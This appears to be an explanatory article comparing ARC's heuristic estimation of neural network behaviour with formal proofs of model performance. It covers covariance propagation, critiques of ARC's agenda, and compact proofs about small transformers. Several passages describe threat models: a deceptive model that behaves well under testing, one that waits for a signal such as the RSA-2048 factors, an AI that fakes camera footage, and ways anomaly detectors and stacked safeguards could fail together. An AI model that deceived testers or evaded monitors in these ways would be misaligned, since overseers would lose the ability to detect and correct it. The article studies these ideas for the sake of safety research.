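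The mechanistic answer is much more accurate here. If the values of λ behave like independent coin flips, their true average should be within about 0.00003 of zero, whereas sampling 10,000 numbers typically gives an error of about 0.01. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to λ's total growing almost as slowly as a total of coin flips would, which number theorists have long expected on heuristic grounds.

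### Means and covariances

The two-neuron network, where h1 = h2 = ReLU(x) and y = h1 − h2 = 0, also shows how an estimator can work through a network's weights. Suppose x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1.

**Mean propagation** tracks only averages. Half the time x is negative and h1 is 0. The rest of the time h1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/2. So the mean of h1 is 1/4, the mean of h2 is the same, and the estimated mean of y is 1/4 − 1/4 = 0. This is correct, but the mean doesn't distinguish this network from one that returns 1 half the time and −1 the other half.

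To find out how far y strays from its mean, we need its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The average of h1² is 1/6, so the variance of h1 is 1/6 − (1/4)² = 5/48, and h2 has the same variance. For a difference, the rule is

Var(h1 − h2) = Var(h1) + Var(h2) − 2Cov(h1, h2)

where the covariance, Cov(h1, h2), is E[h1h2] − E[h1]E[h2]. The presumption of independence sets it to 0, which gives y a variance of 5/48 + 5/48 = 5/24. If the neurons really were independent, y would be more than 1/2 away from zero on 5/16 of inputs, or about 31%.

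**Covariance propagation** also tracks how the neurons vary together. Both neurons compute the same function of x, so E[h1h2] is the average of h1², which is 1/6, and the covariance is 5/48. The variance of y becomes 5/48 + 5/48 − 10/48 = 0, so y always equals its mean. G(Var(y) | π) is therefore 5/24 when π is empty and 0 when π includes the relation between h1 and h2. Every step of this second calculation is exact, so the heuristic argument here amounts to a proof.

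Here the independence assumption made the network look more dangerous than it was. If the output were h1 + h2, the same assumption would make the network look safer than it was. This output exceeds 1.5 whenever x is above 0.75, which happens 1/8 of the time, but treating the neurons as independent gives 1/32, a quarter of the true probability.

Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, sets out covariance propagation for larger ReLU networks whose inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The estimator summarizes each layer by a list of means μ and a table of covariances Σ. It then repeats two steps:

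1. For the weighted sums, it replaces μ with Aμ + b and Σ with AΣAᵀ, where A holds the layer's weights and b holds constants that the layer adds. This step is exact.
2. For the ReLUs, it calculates new means and covariances. A neuron with mean m and standard deviation s before the ReLU has mean mΦ(m/s) + sφ(m/s) after it, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to its left. The estimator then treats the results as Gaussian again.

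The last part of step 2 is a guess, since ReLU turns the whole negative side of the bell curve into a spike at 0. In the two-neuron example, if we replace the uniform x with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, the estimated mean of h1 is 0.23 instead of 0.25. In a deep network, such errors can build up from layer to layer.

Wu also gives a case where this method has a clear advantage over sampling. If x is drawn from a standard bell curve, the probability that ReLU(x − 10) is above 0 is less than 10⁻²³. No feasible number of samples could distinguish this function from one that is always 0, but the formula for the mean does so immediately.

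Tracking every covariance takes a lot of computation, because a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs. An explanation π can reduce the work by listing the pairs that matter, and the estimator sets the remaining covariances to 0. Cumulant propagation extends the method to relations among three or more neurons. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) uses a modern version of cumulant propagation.

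### Explanations that people can't read

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study networks by hand to work out in human terms how a network computes its outputs. ARC argues that they already rely on the presumption of independence. In ARC's example, an early neuron in an image-recognition network responds to curves and passes its signal to a later neuron that also responds to curves. Researchers examine the 5 × 5 grid of weights connecting the two and explain the later neuron's behavior in terms of the earlier one.

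The grid alone could not support a proof, because the later neuron also receives signals from other neurons. One of them might be an "anti-early curve detector" that cancels the early neuron's signal, and a proof would have to rule this out. Interpretability researchers assume that no such neuron exists until someone finds one. ARC considers this assumption reasonable and wants to turn it into a formal method.

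ARC imagines an explanation written in a formal language, which G would use to calculate an estimate. Unlike most interpretability researchers, ARC doesn't need people to understand the explanation. It expects trained networks to contain mathematical structures too complex for anyone to follow in full. A readable explanation would leave out parts of the network, and a rare catastrophe could come from one of those parts.

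If nobody can read an explanation, researchers have to judge it by its results. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, explaining a trained model means producing a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. Researchers can compare that estimate with the true loss, and can use surprise accounting to measure how much the explanation leaves unexplained. But they can't spot a nonsensical explanation by reading it, so G has to be able to distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

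### The main open problem

Nobody knows how to build such an estimator. Christiano and colleagues describe their main open problem as finding one that accepts intuitively valid heuristic arguments without also accepting spurious ones. For example, some formal version of the twin prime argument should lead G to the usual estimate, and G should stay close to that estimate whatever other arguments it receives, including ones designed to push it away. A programmer could meet this standard for any fixed list of problems by storing the answers, so Christiano and colleagues propose testing estimators on problems kept secret from the estimators' designers.

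Covariance propagation fails when it tracks only some pairs of variables. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the estimator sets it to 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, but a square can't have a negative average. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the estimate to 0.42. Christiano and colleagues could repair the method this way for pairs, but they knew of no repair for relations among more variables that avoided an exponential increase in computation.

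A dishonest choice of arguments causes a different problem. Suppose 500 1s and 500 −1s are added together, so the total is 0. G's default estimate is also 0. If someone shows it only the 1s, its estimate rises to 500, although every argument it received was correct. Letting a second person argue for a lower total does not always help, because one side may have arguments that move the estimate further. The paper tentatively suggests that serious failures of this kind affect only badly behaved quantities, and says that if they affected all quantities, the whole project would be in question.

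By March 2025, according to Wu, researchers still had neither a satisfactory list of conditions for G nor an estimator that met them. ARC has since concentrated on estimators for particular kinds of network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes ARC's success with networks whose weights are random as part of the "base case". Trained networks are harder because training adds structure, which an explanation has to convey to the estimator. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that, for this part of the program, ARC doesn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

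*Returning to ARC* (2026), by the institute's executive director, separates the program into two bets. The director thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable below 50%. The director also estimates about a 10% chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

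## The case against relying on either

ARC's director gives the institute about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and the largest program for formal proofs has shifted from verifying AI models to verifying the software they write. Some researchers conclude that neither kind of certificate will be ready when developers of the most capable models need it. If they are right, developers will have to rely on testing, monitoring and other partial evidence.

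### What a proof leaves out

In 2021 the Perseverance rover landed on Mars with software that engineers had checked using a formal verification tool. Dickson (2024) points out in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the engineers knew bugs in the code wouldn't cause a failure, but had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't crash the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

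Dickson expects a wider gap for AI, because the most serious threats involve human bodies and minds. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require an accurate model of what it does to a person. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm. Misinformation may be even harder to model. A chatbot's developer can't know where an answer will end up, and a genuine photograph can mislead people if someone posts it out of context.

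Another of Dickson's objections applies to heuristic estimates as well. A certificate describes one network, but someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the company is running that network. To check this, outsiders would have to keep inspecting the hardware and code, and Dickson doubts that AI companies would agree to that.

One commenter called the article a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested narrower specifications, such as a DNA synthesizer that cannot make certain known pathogens. Steve Omohundro, co-author of another paper that Dickson criticizes, gave a similar reply. He proposed that a regulator digitally sign the DNA sequences it considers safe and that the synthesizer make only those sequences. The proof only has to cover this restriction, so nobody needs to simulate a human body, but the regulator still has to judge which sequences are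 safe.

Omohundro also suggested that AI-designed bridges could come with proofs that they follow engineers' existing design rules. Another commenter objected that those rules work because the people using them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to collapse could probably make it do so without breaking any of them. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice is unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries, and proposed proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of attackers.

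It is harder to prove that a program won't harm anything else. In a third commenter's example, a program sends a remote database a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, a proof would have to account for the flaws in every system the program might reach.

Omohundro's reply narrows the near-term aim to building infrastructure that a hostile AI can't exploit, and excludes "detecting bad thoughts in huge transformer neural nets". This avoids much of Dickson's criticism but, like ARIA's revised program, leaves the network itself without a certificate.

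The two also disagreed about how much AI would help. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. AI has since reached that level, but this doesn't address Dickson's objection. Dickson had already accepted that AI would get better at proofs, but doubted that it would soon produce the models of the world that the proofs need.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that even with a formal world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds thinks that effort would be better spent studying specific threats directly, and considers a network with a few billion weights far too large for verifiers to handle usefully. Even the image classifier in the 2026 competition had only 138 million weights.

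Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behavior are fundamental as well as practical. As part of the argument, Young proves that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. Like the similar result for ReLU networks, this concerns only the worst case.

### Facts with no explanation in the weights

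The most detailed criticism of heuristic estimates comes from David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left after becoming skeptical of its plan. In his three-post series *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he puts the chance that the full plan will work at about 0%, whereas his colleagues usually said 10–20%. ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the objections.

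The first post is about ARC's hope of finding an explanation for any behavior observed in a network. Some behavior doesn't seem to have one. The early language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in its training text. The reasons for that are in American history, not in the network's weights. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to take the pairing as given, which Matolcsi calls an empirical regularity.

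Accepting too many brute facts, which an explanation takes as given, would be dangerous. If "the model behaves well whenever testers ask it to" counted as a brute fact, the explanation would leave unexplained the behavior that a deceptive model uses to pass testing.

Trying to explain too much is also a problem. A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, with nothing in its weights connecting the two, even though gravity explains both. A program searching for the best explanation might then use more compute to rediscover Newton's physics than the developers used to train the model, and it could run out of compute before it reached anything relevant to deception. Matolcsi knew of no good way to steer the search.

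In 2026 a researcher who had rejoined ARC replied under the post that ARC now had much clearer answers. It had been willing to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a chess queen being worth nine pawns. Now it wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system, and to accept unexplained facts only about data from an unknown source. For example, an estimator should be able to predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than playing out a batch of games would.

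ARC would prefer to use as data the simplest facts that account for the model's performance. The link between "Barack" and "Obama", for example, takes up a tiny part of the weights. The claim that the model always behaves well when asked is about as complicated as the whole model, so a search for simple facts should not select it.

ARC also now wants a single explanation π that captures all the structure the model has learned, instead of expecting to choose which behaviors to explain. This explanation would be about as long as the list of weights. The estimator would work out the remaining, unstructured details itself, as far as its computing budget allowed.

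These answers are easier to test than the ones Matolcsi heard. If ARC can't predict the effect of losing a queen, it can't excuse the failure by calling the queen's value a brute fact. But the researcher admits that these answers also make the plan more ambitious, and ARC is far from carrying it out. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, ARC's director acknowledged that the institute could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

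Some of a model's success depends on things outside it. If a model does arithmetic by running Python code, it gets the right answers partly because Python works. ARC plans to learn such facts from data, much as in ordinary machine learning.

Outcomes that depend on other people or AIs are harder to explain safely. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and their job is to stock the shelves. That explanation is sensible, but the same kind of reasoning can hide a disaster. Suppose an AI's job is to make sure that security cameras show a diamond in a vault. "It is competent, and that is its job" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or steals it and fakes the footage. The same problem arises when an AI builds another AI to do the work. The ARC researcher agreed, and said that ARC's methods offer no guarantee about the second AI.

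ARC wants to build the explanation while the model is being trained, starting with the first and largest stage of training. If a company instead keeps adapting a base model that it trained years earlier, Matolcsi believes ARC would have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

### Using the explanations

Matolcsi's second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, is about how ARC could use good explanations, if it found them, to notice when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason. In the training examples, the cameras show the diamond because it is in the vault. If the AI later steals the diamond and fakes the footage, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes, and the detector should raise an alarm.

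Matolcsi doubts that anyone can define "unusual" in the right way. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of nanobots, which never appeared in the examples, and the AI saves the diamond by building a swarm of its own. The diamond is then in the vault for a new reason, so the detector may raise a false alarm. It may also miss a real betrayal, because a deceptive model behaves well in training and later turns on people for what is, in a sense, the same reason, to gain power.

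ARC's proposed remedy relies on half-finished tampering leaving contradictory evidence. Removing half the steps from an honest plan to guard the diamond may let the robber steal it, but all the cameras will show the same thing. If we instead remove half the steps from a plan to fake the footage, one camera may show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. However, the robber might be the one tampering with the cameras. Removing half of an honest AI's defenses would then produce the same contradiction and make the AI look guilty of tampering. According to Matolcsi, ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

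ARC has since largely deprioritized anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* reports tests of many simpler detectors that use a model's internal features. Some detectors worked well on particular tasks, but none worked well on all of them.

Matolcsi's third post discusses estimating the probability of a catastrophe. A model might become dangerous only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, presuming independence gives an estimate of about eight dangerous prompts per trillion, but the true rate could be as high as two in 10,000 if the properties always occur together. The true rate depends on what people write, so the model's weights may contain no information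 about it.

ARC held that an estimate only has to reflect what the model "knows" about such correlations. Matolcsi thought this was a reasonable goal but never learned exactly what "knows" meant. This standard also makes the estimate less useful for predicting ordinary accidents, because a model may have no information about how often users will trigger its failures.

A newer answer, from *A Mike's-Eye View*, is to learn about the inputs by sampling and analyze only the model mechanistically. The reasoning is that training may have shaped the weights to fool us, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way. This should work for common prompts, but it doesn't help much with the three rare properties, because 10,000 samples contain too few examples to estimate how often the properties occur together.

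A deceptive model could also wait for a signal that no tester can produce. In an example Matolcsi takes from Christiano, the signal is the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could factor when the post appeared. The chance that any set of test inputs would include the right factors is astronomically small, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be too small to help developers train the behavior away.

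Another ARC researcher, replying to the first post, counted these tiny estimates, false alarms and empirical regularities among the most worrying objections. But the researcher thought the best case for ARC's work didn't depend on the full plan. If ARC could develop a formal framework for heuristic arguments and apply it convincingly to neural networks, it would probably be useful for something, just as a complete human-readable account of a network would be.

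Matolcsi answered that even this framework would have to deal with empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, the researcher largely agreed, because any realistically dangerous model will have learned from real-world data. The fallback requires less of ARC, but it doesn't avoid the obstacle that worries Matolcsi most.

### Many partial safeguards

Some interpretability researchers have reached a similar conclusion about their own field. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) argues that current research is unlikely to produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, whether by studying their internals or by any other means. One difficulty Nanda raises is how researchers who found no sign of deception inside a model would know they hadn't missed it. Nanda helped found mechanistic interpretability and works at Google DeepMind, but told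 Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

Nanda still favors investing in interpretability as one layer of defense, alongside others such as honeypots (staged situations designed to trick a model into revealing its intentions) and extra training that makes a model more forthcoming. Hatfield-Dodds also recommends a portfolio of approaches that includes formal verification. On this view, nobody should count on getting certificates, even though they are worth having.

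The protection gained by combining safeguards depends on whether they fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten. If their misses are independent, only one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same actions, the second and third add nothing. A developer who multiplies the miss rates is assuming independence, but a model that can recognize tests might defeat several safeguards at once.

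ARC's director makes a similar criticism in *Returning to ARC*, arguing that current methods could all fail together once people can no longer recognize malicious behavior even when someone points it out. The director estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and presents ARC's work as a backup. This is compatible with much of the skeptics' case, since a backup can be worth developing even if it will probably fail.

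Relying on tests also means accepting that they can't detect very rare failures. A model that fails once in 100,000 uses will usually pass all 10,000 tests, as will one that fails once in a trillion. Monitoring could reveal the difference soon after release, and developers could then withdraw the less reliable model, but one of its early failures could already have been catastrophic.

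## Why proofs about trained networks come out loose

Most proofs in the verification competition cover small changes to a single image. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried to prove something closer to a safety claim, namely how accurate a trained network is over every input it can receive. They chose a task simple enough that they could compare what each proof established with the network's true accuracy. ARC, which funded the project, also published a heuristic estimate for the same kind of network.

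The network is a small transformer that reads a sequence of four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. The researchers trained 151 models from different random starting points, which on average gave the right answer for 99.92% of sequences.

### From explanation to proof

The transformer computes a score for each possible answer from 0 to 63 and outputs the answer with the highest score. The scores come mainly from an attention head, which gives each of the four numbers a weight and takes a weighted average of their contributions.

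By studying the trained weights, the researchers found that the head does two things. It gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of one. In the sequence 12, 40, 41, 20, for example, 41 gets about 77% of the weight and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The head also copies, meaning that each number mainly raises its own score as an answer. Together these make 41 the answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one sequence in 7,000 has a maximum that small.

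The part of the transformer that handles the order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path that lets the last number affect the scores without going through the attention head.

Each proof combines a program that takes a model's weights and returns a percentage with a mathematical argument that this percentage never exceeds the model's true accuracy. The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million sequences. It takes about a minute, gives the exact accuracy, and requires no understanding of the model. Gross told Filan in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* that for sequences of 20 numbers instead of four, this would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4.

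The researchers wrote 101 shorter proof strategies. The one they call "cubic" uses the fact that the model relies mostly on a single number. Consider the sequence 10, 30, 50, 20. Instead of running the model on it, the proof checks two simpler sequences:

- 10, 10, 50, 20
- 30, 30, 50, 20

Because the head takes a weighted average, the original sequence's margin between the right answer and any wrong one lies between the margins for the two simpler sequences. If the model gets both of those right, it must get the original right too, so the proof has to check fewer than 200,000 cases instead of 16.8 million sequences. But if the model fails on either simpler sequence, the proof has to count the original as a failure, even if the model gets it right. The proof also assumes the least favorable order of the numbers. As a result, it guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

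Shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees:

| Proof strategy | Main simplification | Average proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Checks sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Takes the worst case over all sufficiently small numbers at once | 70.2% |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | Also approximates these two parts and bounds what is left over | 61.0% |
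| Quadratic attention and direct path | Bounds the attention leftovers without multiplying any matrices together | 28.3% |
| A naive low-rank variant | Uses a cruder bound on the leftovers | 0.0003% |

The last guarantee covers about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, which is fewer than the 64 sequences that repeat one number four times.

For a safety claim, the error rate matters more than the accuracy. The models are wrong on about 0.08% of sequences, but the cubic proof only bounds their error rate at 4.7%, about 60 times as high. The proof that guarantees 28.3% accuracy only bounds it at 71.7%.

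### Setting everything else to its worst value

Researchers often test an explanation of a network by ablation. They overwrite the parts that are unimportant according to the explanation, and the explanation passes if the network still works. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of the numbers' order on attention, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

A proof needs a stricter test, which the paper calls pessimal ablation. The proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out takes the most damaging value, because it hasn't ruled that value out.

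The sub-cubic proof shows how this loses accuracy. Checking every smaller number individually would take too long, so the proof bounds how much weight such a number could draw and, separately, how much such a number could raise a wrong answer's score. These two worst cases may come from different numbers, so the proof might combine the weight of 47 with the misleading contribution of 3, although no number has both. The proof also provides no guarantee for sequences in which the second-largest number is too close to the largest. In one model that the paper examines in detail, those make up about 6.9% of all sequences.

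Some of this loss is avoidable. Suppose one part of a network adds 5 to the right answer's score when the last number is even and subtracts 5 when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The two always cancel, but a proof that bounds them separately must allow for a total of −10, just as interval arithmetic gave loose bounds for the two identical neurons. A proof can avoid this by averaging one part's effect for each value of the input they share, then adding that average to the other part before taking the worst case. This raises the sub-cubic guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

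### How small errors compound

The largest losses come from approximating the attention scores, which determine the weights. The scores form a 64-by-64 table, with one row for each possible last number and one column for each number the head might attend to. The table is very nearly rank one, which means that multiplying one list of row values by one list of column values closely approximates it. The row values are almost constant and the column values rise steadily, so larger numbers get more weight whatever the last number is. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest.

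The remainder after removing the main patterns looks like noise. In the model examined in detail, it changes the difference between any two scores in a row by at most about 1.85. The score rises by about 7 in the same units from one number to the next, so the noise alone can't reverse a typical step.

Proving this is easy if we compute the whole remainder. But the table is the product of four matrices, and the shortest proofs don't have time to multiply them. They have to bound the product from the sizes of its factors, and the bound depends heavily on how they do this:

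- Multiplying the matrices part of the way and bounding only the last step gives 5.67.
- The most that each of the four matrices can stretch a vector is about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying these together, with a further factor of √2 for comparing two scores, gives about 43.
- Bounding the effect of one matrix after another, row by row, gives 97.
- Using only the overall size of each matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, gives 2,732.

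A bound of 43 equals about six steps, so the proof can't rule out that noise makes the head score 35 above 40. A bound of 2,732 is useless because the scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440.

The figure of 43 is too high because it rests on the assumption that the direction one matrix stretches most is also the direction the next one stretches most. These directions mostly don't line up. The four matrices together stretch a vector by at most 7.6, whereas multiplying their separate limits gives about 30.

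Replacing the partly multiplied bound on the attention noise with the row-by-row one cuts the proven accuracy from 64% to 29%, even though the model and the explanation of how it finds the largest number stay the same.

A simpler calculation shows why depth makes this worse. Suppose each layer adds up 32 values after multiplying each by a random +1 or −1. The total typically grows by a factor of √32 per layer because most of the terms cancel, but in the worst case it grows by a factor of 32. After ten layers, the worst-case bound is 32⁵, or about 34 million, times the typical value.

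Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that the failure of random errors to build up across layers often has no short explanation. If so, a better understanding of the algorithm won't be enough to tighten the proof, because the looseness comes from the parts that aren't doing anything. They suggest that heuristic guarantees about the typical case might help.

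The noise wasn't perfectly random, though. When the researchers replaced the entries of the leftover matrices with random ones of similar size, the largest difference between scores averaged 1.31, compared with the actual 1.85. So an estimate that assumed the leftovers were random would be about 30% too low. That is far closer than most of the proven bounds, but underestimating the difference is more dangerous than overestimating it.

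### Estimating the errors instead

The heuristic estimate comes from *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024). It follows roughly the same analysis as the cubic proof but, as ARC explains, approximates the error terms instead of bounding them.

Wu's model has the same design as those in the proofs but takes ten numbers rather than four. All ten must be different, which leaves more than 10¹⁷ possible inputs, far too many to run them all. Wu also estimated a slightly different quantity, the average probability the model gives to the right answer. The results are therefore not a direct comparison on one set of weights.

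For each possible maximum, the estimator follows the calculation through the transformer:

1. It works out the range of attention scores that the maximum and the other numbers can receive. It summarizes each range by ten values, the average of the lowest tenth, the next tenth, and so on. Apart from this rounding, the step is exact.
2. It converts the scores into weights. The maximum's weight is X/(X + Y₁ + … + Y₉), where X comes from the maximum and the Ys come from the other nine numbers. The estimator treats all ten as independent.
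3. It adds up the contributions to each possible answer's score, again treating them as independent, and converts the scores into a probability for the right answer.

To combine two independent quantities, each represented by ten values, the estimator computes the result for all 100 pairs of values, sorts the results and averages them in groups of ten. A proof would have to allow for the worst pair, whereas the estimator gives each pair only 1% of the weight.

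The estimate was 0.99992, and the true value, measured on sampled inputs, was 0.99990. The estimate was much closer to the true value than the cubic proof's 95.3%, but the model was so accurate that guessing 1 would also have been off by only 0.0001.

In a harder test, Wu damaged 100 copies of the model by adding random noise to every weight. The estimates for these copies were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten values to summarize each range lowered the estimates. Wu was "somewhat satisfied" and noted that there were few settings to adjust and that none had been tuned to improve the results.

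An average error of 2.5 points is still smaller than the cubic proof's gap of 4.6 points. But the proof can never overstate a model's accuracy, whereas Wu's estimator usually did. A regulator who required 95% accuracy could rely on the proof, but would first need to know how far off the estimate might be before using it.

### Better explanations, tighter bounds

If the proofs were loose only because the researchers' explanations were incomplete, better explanations should tighten them, and there is some evidence that they do. Among the 151 models, proofs of the same kind gave tighter guarantees for those whose attention tables were closer to rank one. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports that, for networks trained on group operations such as combining two rotations of a shape, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound without lengthening the proof.

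*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 59. Unlike the transformers in the first study, these networks depend on a layer of ReLU neurons, which is harder to analyze. The neurons turn out to approximate the area under a wavy curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, with a width and height set by its weights, and the total area is greatest for the correct answer.

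To prove that the rectangles approximate the area well, Yip and colleagues used the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from the point where a neuron measures the curve, the rectangle's height can be wrong by at most 2d. Adding up these errors gave a bound on the total error of 48% to 70% of the true area in the main model, depending on which of four wave frequencies the neurons used. The actual errors were 3–5%.

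The bounds were more than ten times too high, even with a good explanation of what the neurons were doing, because the errors from rectangles that are too tall largely cancel the errors from those that are too short. Yip and colleagues could see this happening but didn't know how to prove it without a lot of computation. Their explanation still helped. In most of the other models they trained, the typical bound was about 40%, compared with 85% for a proof that ignored the rectangles.

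In the interview with Filan, Gross said that nearly all the work in the proofs about both the largest-number and group-operation networks went into error terms, which meant showing that the real network was close enough to an idealized version of it. Working out what the idealized version would do took little effort.

### Proofs that use probability

Some looseness comes from rare inputs that the network does get wrong. Suppose a transformer trained to find the largest of 20 numbers receives nineteen 62s and one 63. If the 63 gets 3.4 times as much attention as each 62, it still gets only 15% of the total, so the transformer may well answer 62. A proof can't rule out errors on such inputs, though it can show that the inputs are rare.

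To bound the probability of a wrong answer, we define a sum S with one term per input number, arranged so that the model can be wrong only if S is above 0. For any positive λ, the probability that S is above 0 is at most the average of e^(λS). If the input numbers are independent, that average is a product with one factor per number, which is easy to compute. We then choose the λ that gives the lowest bound.

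For example, suppose each of 20 terms is +1 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise. A worst-case bound allows S to be as high as 20. Here the best λ makes every factor 0.6, which proves that S is above 0 with probability at most 0.6²⁰, or about 0.004%. This bound is higher than the true probability but low enough to be useful.

This proof can validly use independence because the input numbers are independent draws. The same argument can't show that the leftovers in four weight matrices cancel out, because training has fixed those weights and nothing guarantees that they behave like random draws.

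Filan suggested another use of probability, computing a random sample of the leftover entries and inferring that the rest are small. This would give a statistical guarantee about the weights instead of a proof. Gross thought the idea was promising but hadn't worked out the details. He also thinks of heuristic arguments as proofs about the structured parts of a network combined with default estimates or sampling for the parts that look random, though he says this is his own view and not ARC's.

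### Changing the network to fit the proof

Gross said in 2025 that he had found no fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs. But he didn't expect compact proofs about deployed language models unless developers retrained the models to make such proofs possible. He thought the best proof about an unmodified model would amount to running the model on almost every input and merging a few nearly identical cases, such as two capitalizations of the same word.

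Retraining could remove noise that has no function. Other noise is a side effect of parts that do useful work elsewhere in the network, so developers can't just delete it. Gross's example is a large set of random directions in a space with many dimensions. Almost all of them are nearly at right angles to each other, so they barely interfere, but proving this means checking every pair. If developers chose the directions by a systematic rule, one argument could cover every pair. Gross thought this might be worth the effort for models used where the stakes are extremely high.

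So the looseness depends partly on the network and partly on the prover's skill. ARC could still be right that provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, because nobody has yet shown that developers can retrain a powerful model to be verifiable without making it much less capable. The small image classifiers in the verification competition lost a lot of accuracy when developers trained them this way.

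*Interactions between crosscoder features*, published in June 2026, tries to automate the proofs for a language model with 33 million weights that writes children's stories. It uses a crosscoder, a separate network trained to describe the activity in all of the model's layers as a combination of a few features from a long list. The proof treats this description as correct and then bounds how far the real model departs from it. At each layer, the error is at most

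(error from the previous layer) × K + (new error)

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. Much of the new error comes from features that interact inside a neuron, because the proof assumes that one feature dominates each neuron.

The researchers retrained the crosscoder to reduce these interactions, without changing the language model. The dominant feature's average share of the input to each neuron rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in the crosscoder. The resulting bounds are useful for individual ReLU layers but still too loose to be of any use for the whole model.

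Another way to get a tight proof is to prove a narrower claim. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) produces certificates for attention heads in pretrained transformers. Each certificate covers only small changes to a particular input. It can guarantee, for instance, that a head keeps attending most to the same few words under those changes, but it can't establish how the head behaves on text in general.

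## How accurate heuristic estimates are compared with sampling

Wu's estimates for the damaged largest-number models were about 2.5 percentage points too high. To judge that error, we need to know how accurate another method would be with the same amount of computation. ARC had no such benchmark for its estimates until 2025, when it chose sampling. It said a mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as the average of as many random runs as the same amount of computation allows.

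This standard is demanding because sampling works on every network. It is also easy to test by experiment, and sometimes by proof, unlike the coherence conditions from 2022.

ARC had a reason to think that mechanistic estimates could be as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. For example, a circuit might output 1 on 49% of its inputs instead of the predicted 50%, a gap that sampling reveals after about 10,000 runs. ARC argues that if the gap is too large to be chance, something about the circuit's structure must cause it. An explanation can describe that structure, and the estimator can use the computation of 10,000 runs to work out whatever the explanation leaves open.

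### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. A first version is that every kind of network has an estimator G, and every set of weights θ has a short explanation π that makes G's estimate as accurate as sampling. But this version allows π to state the answer and G to copy it, without using anything about how the network works.

ARC solves this by giving the network a second input, c, called the context. G has to estimate the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c. If c is 100 bits long, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to list in π, so π has to describe how the network works.

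The full principle says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for all weights θ there is an explanation π at most proportional in length to θ, such that G meets three conditions for every error tolerance ε:

- **Runtime:** G takes time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is proportional to the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
- **Error:** E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
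- **Method:** G is mechanistic.

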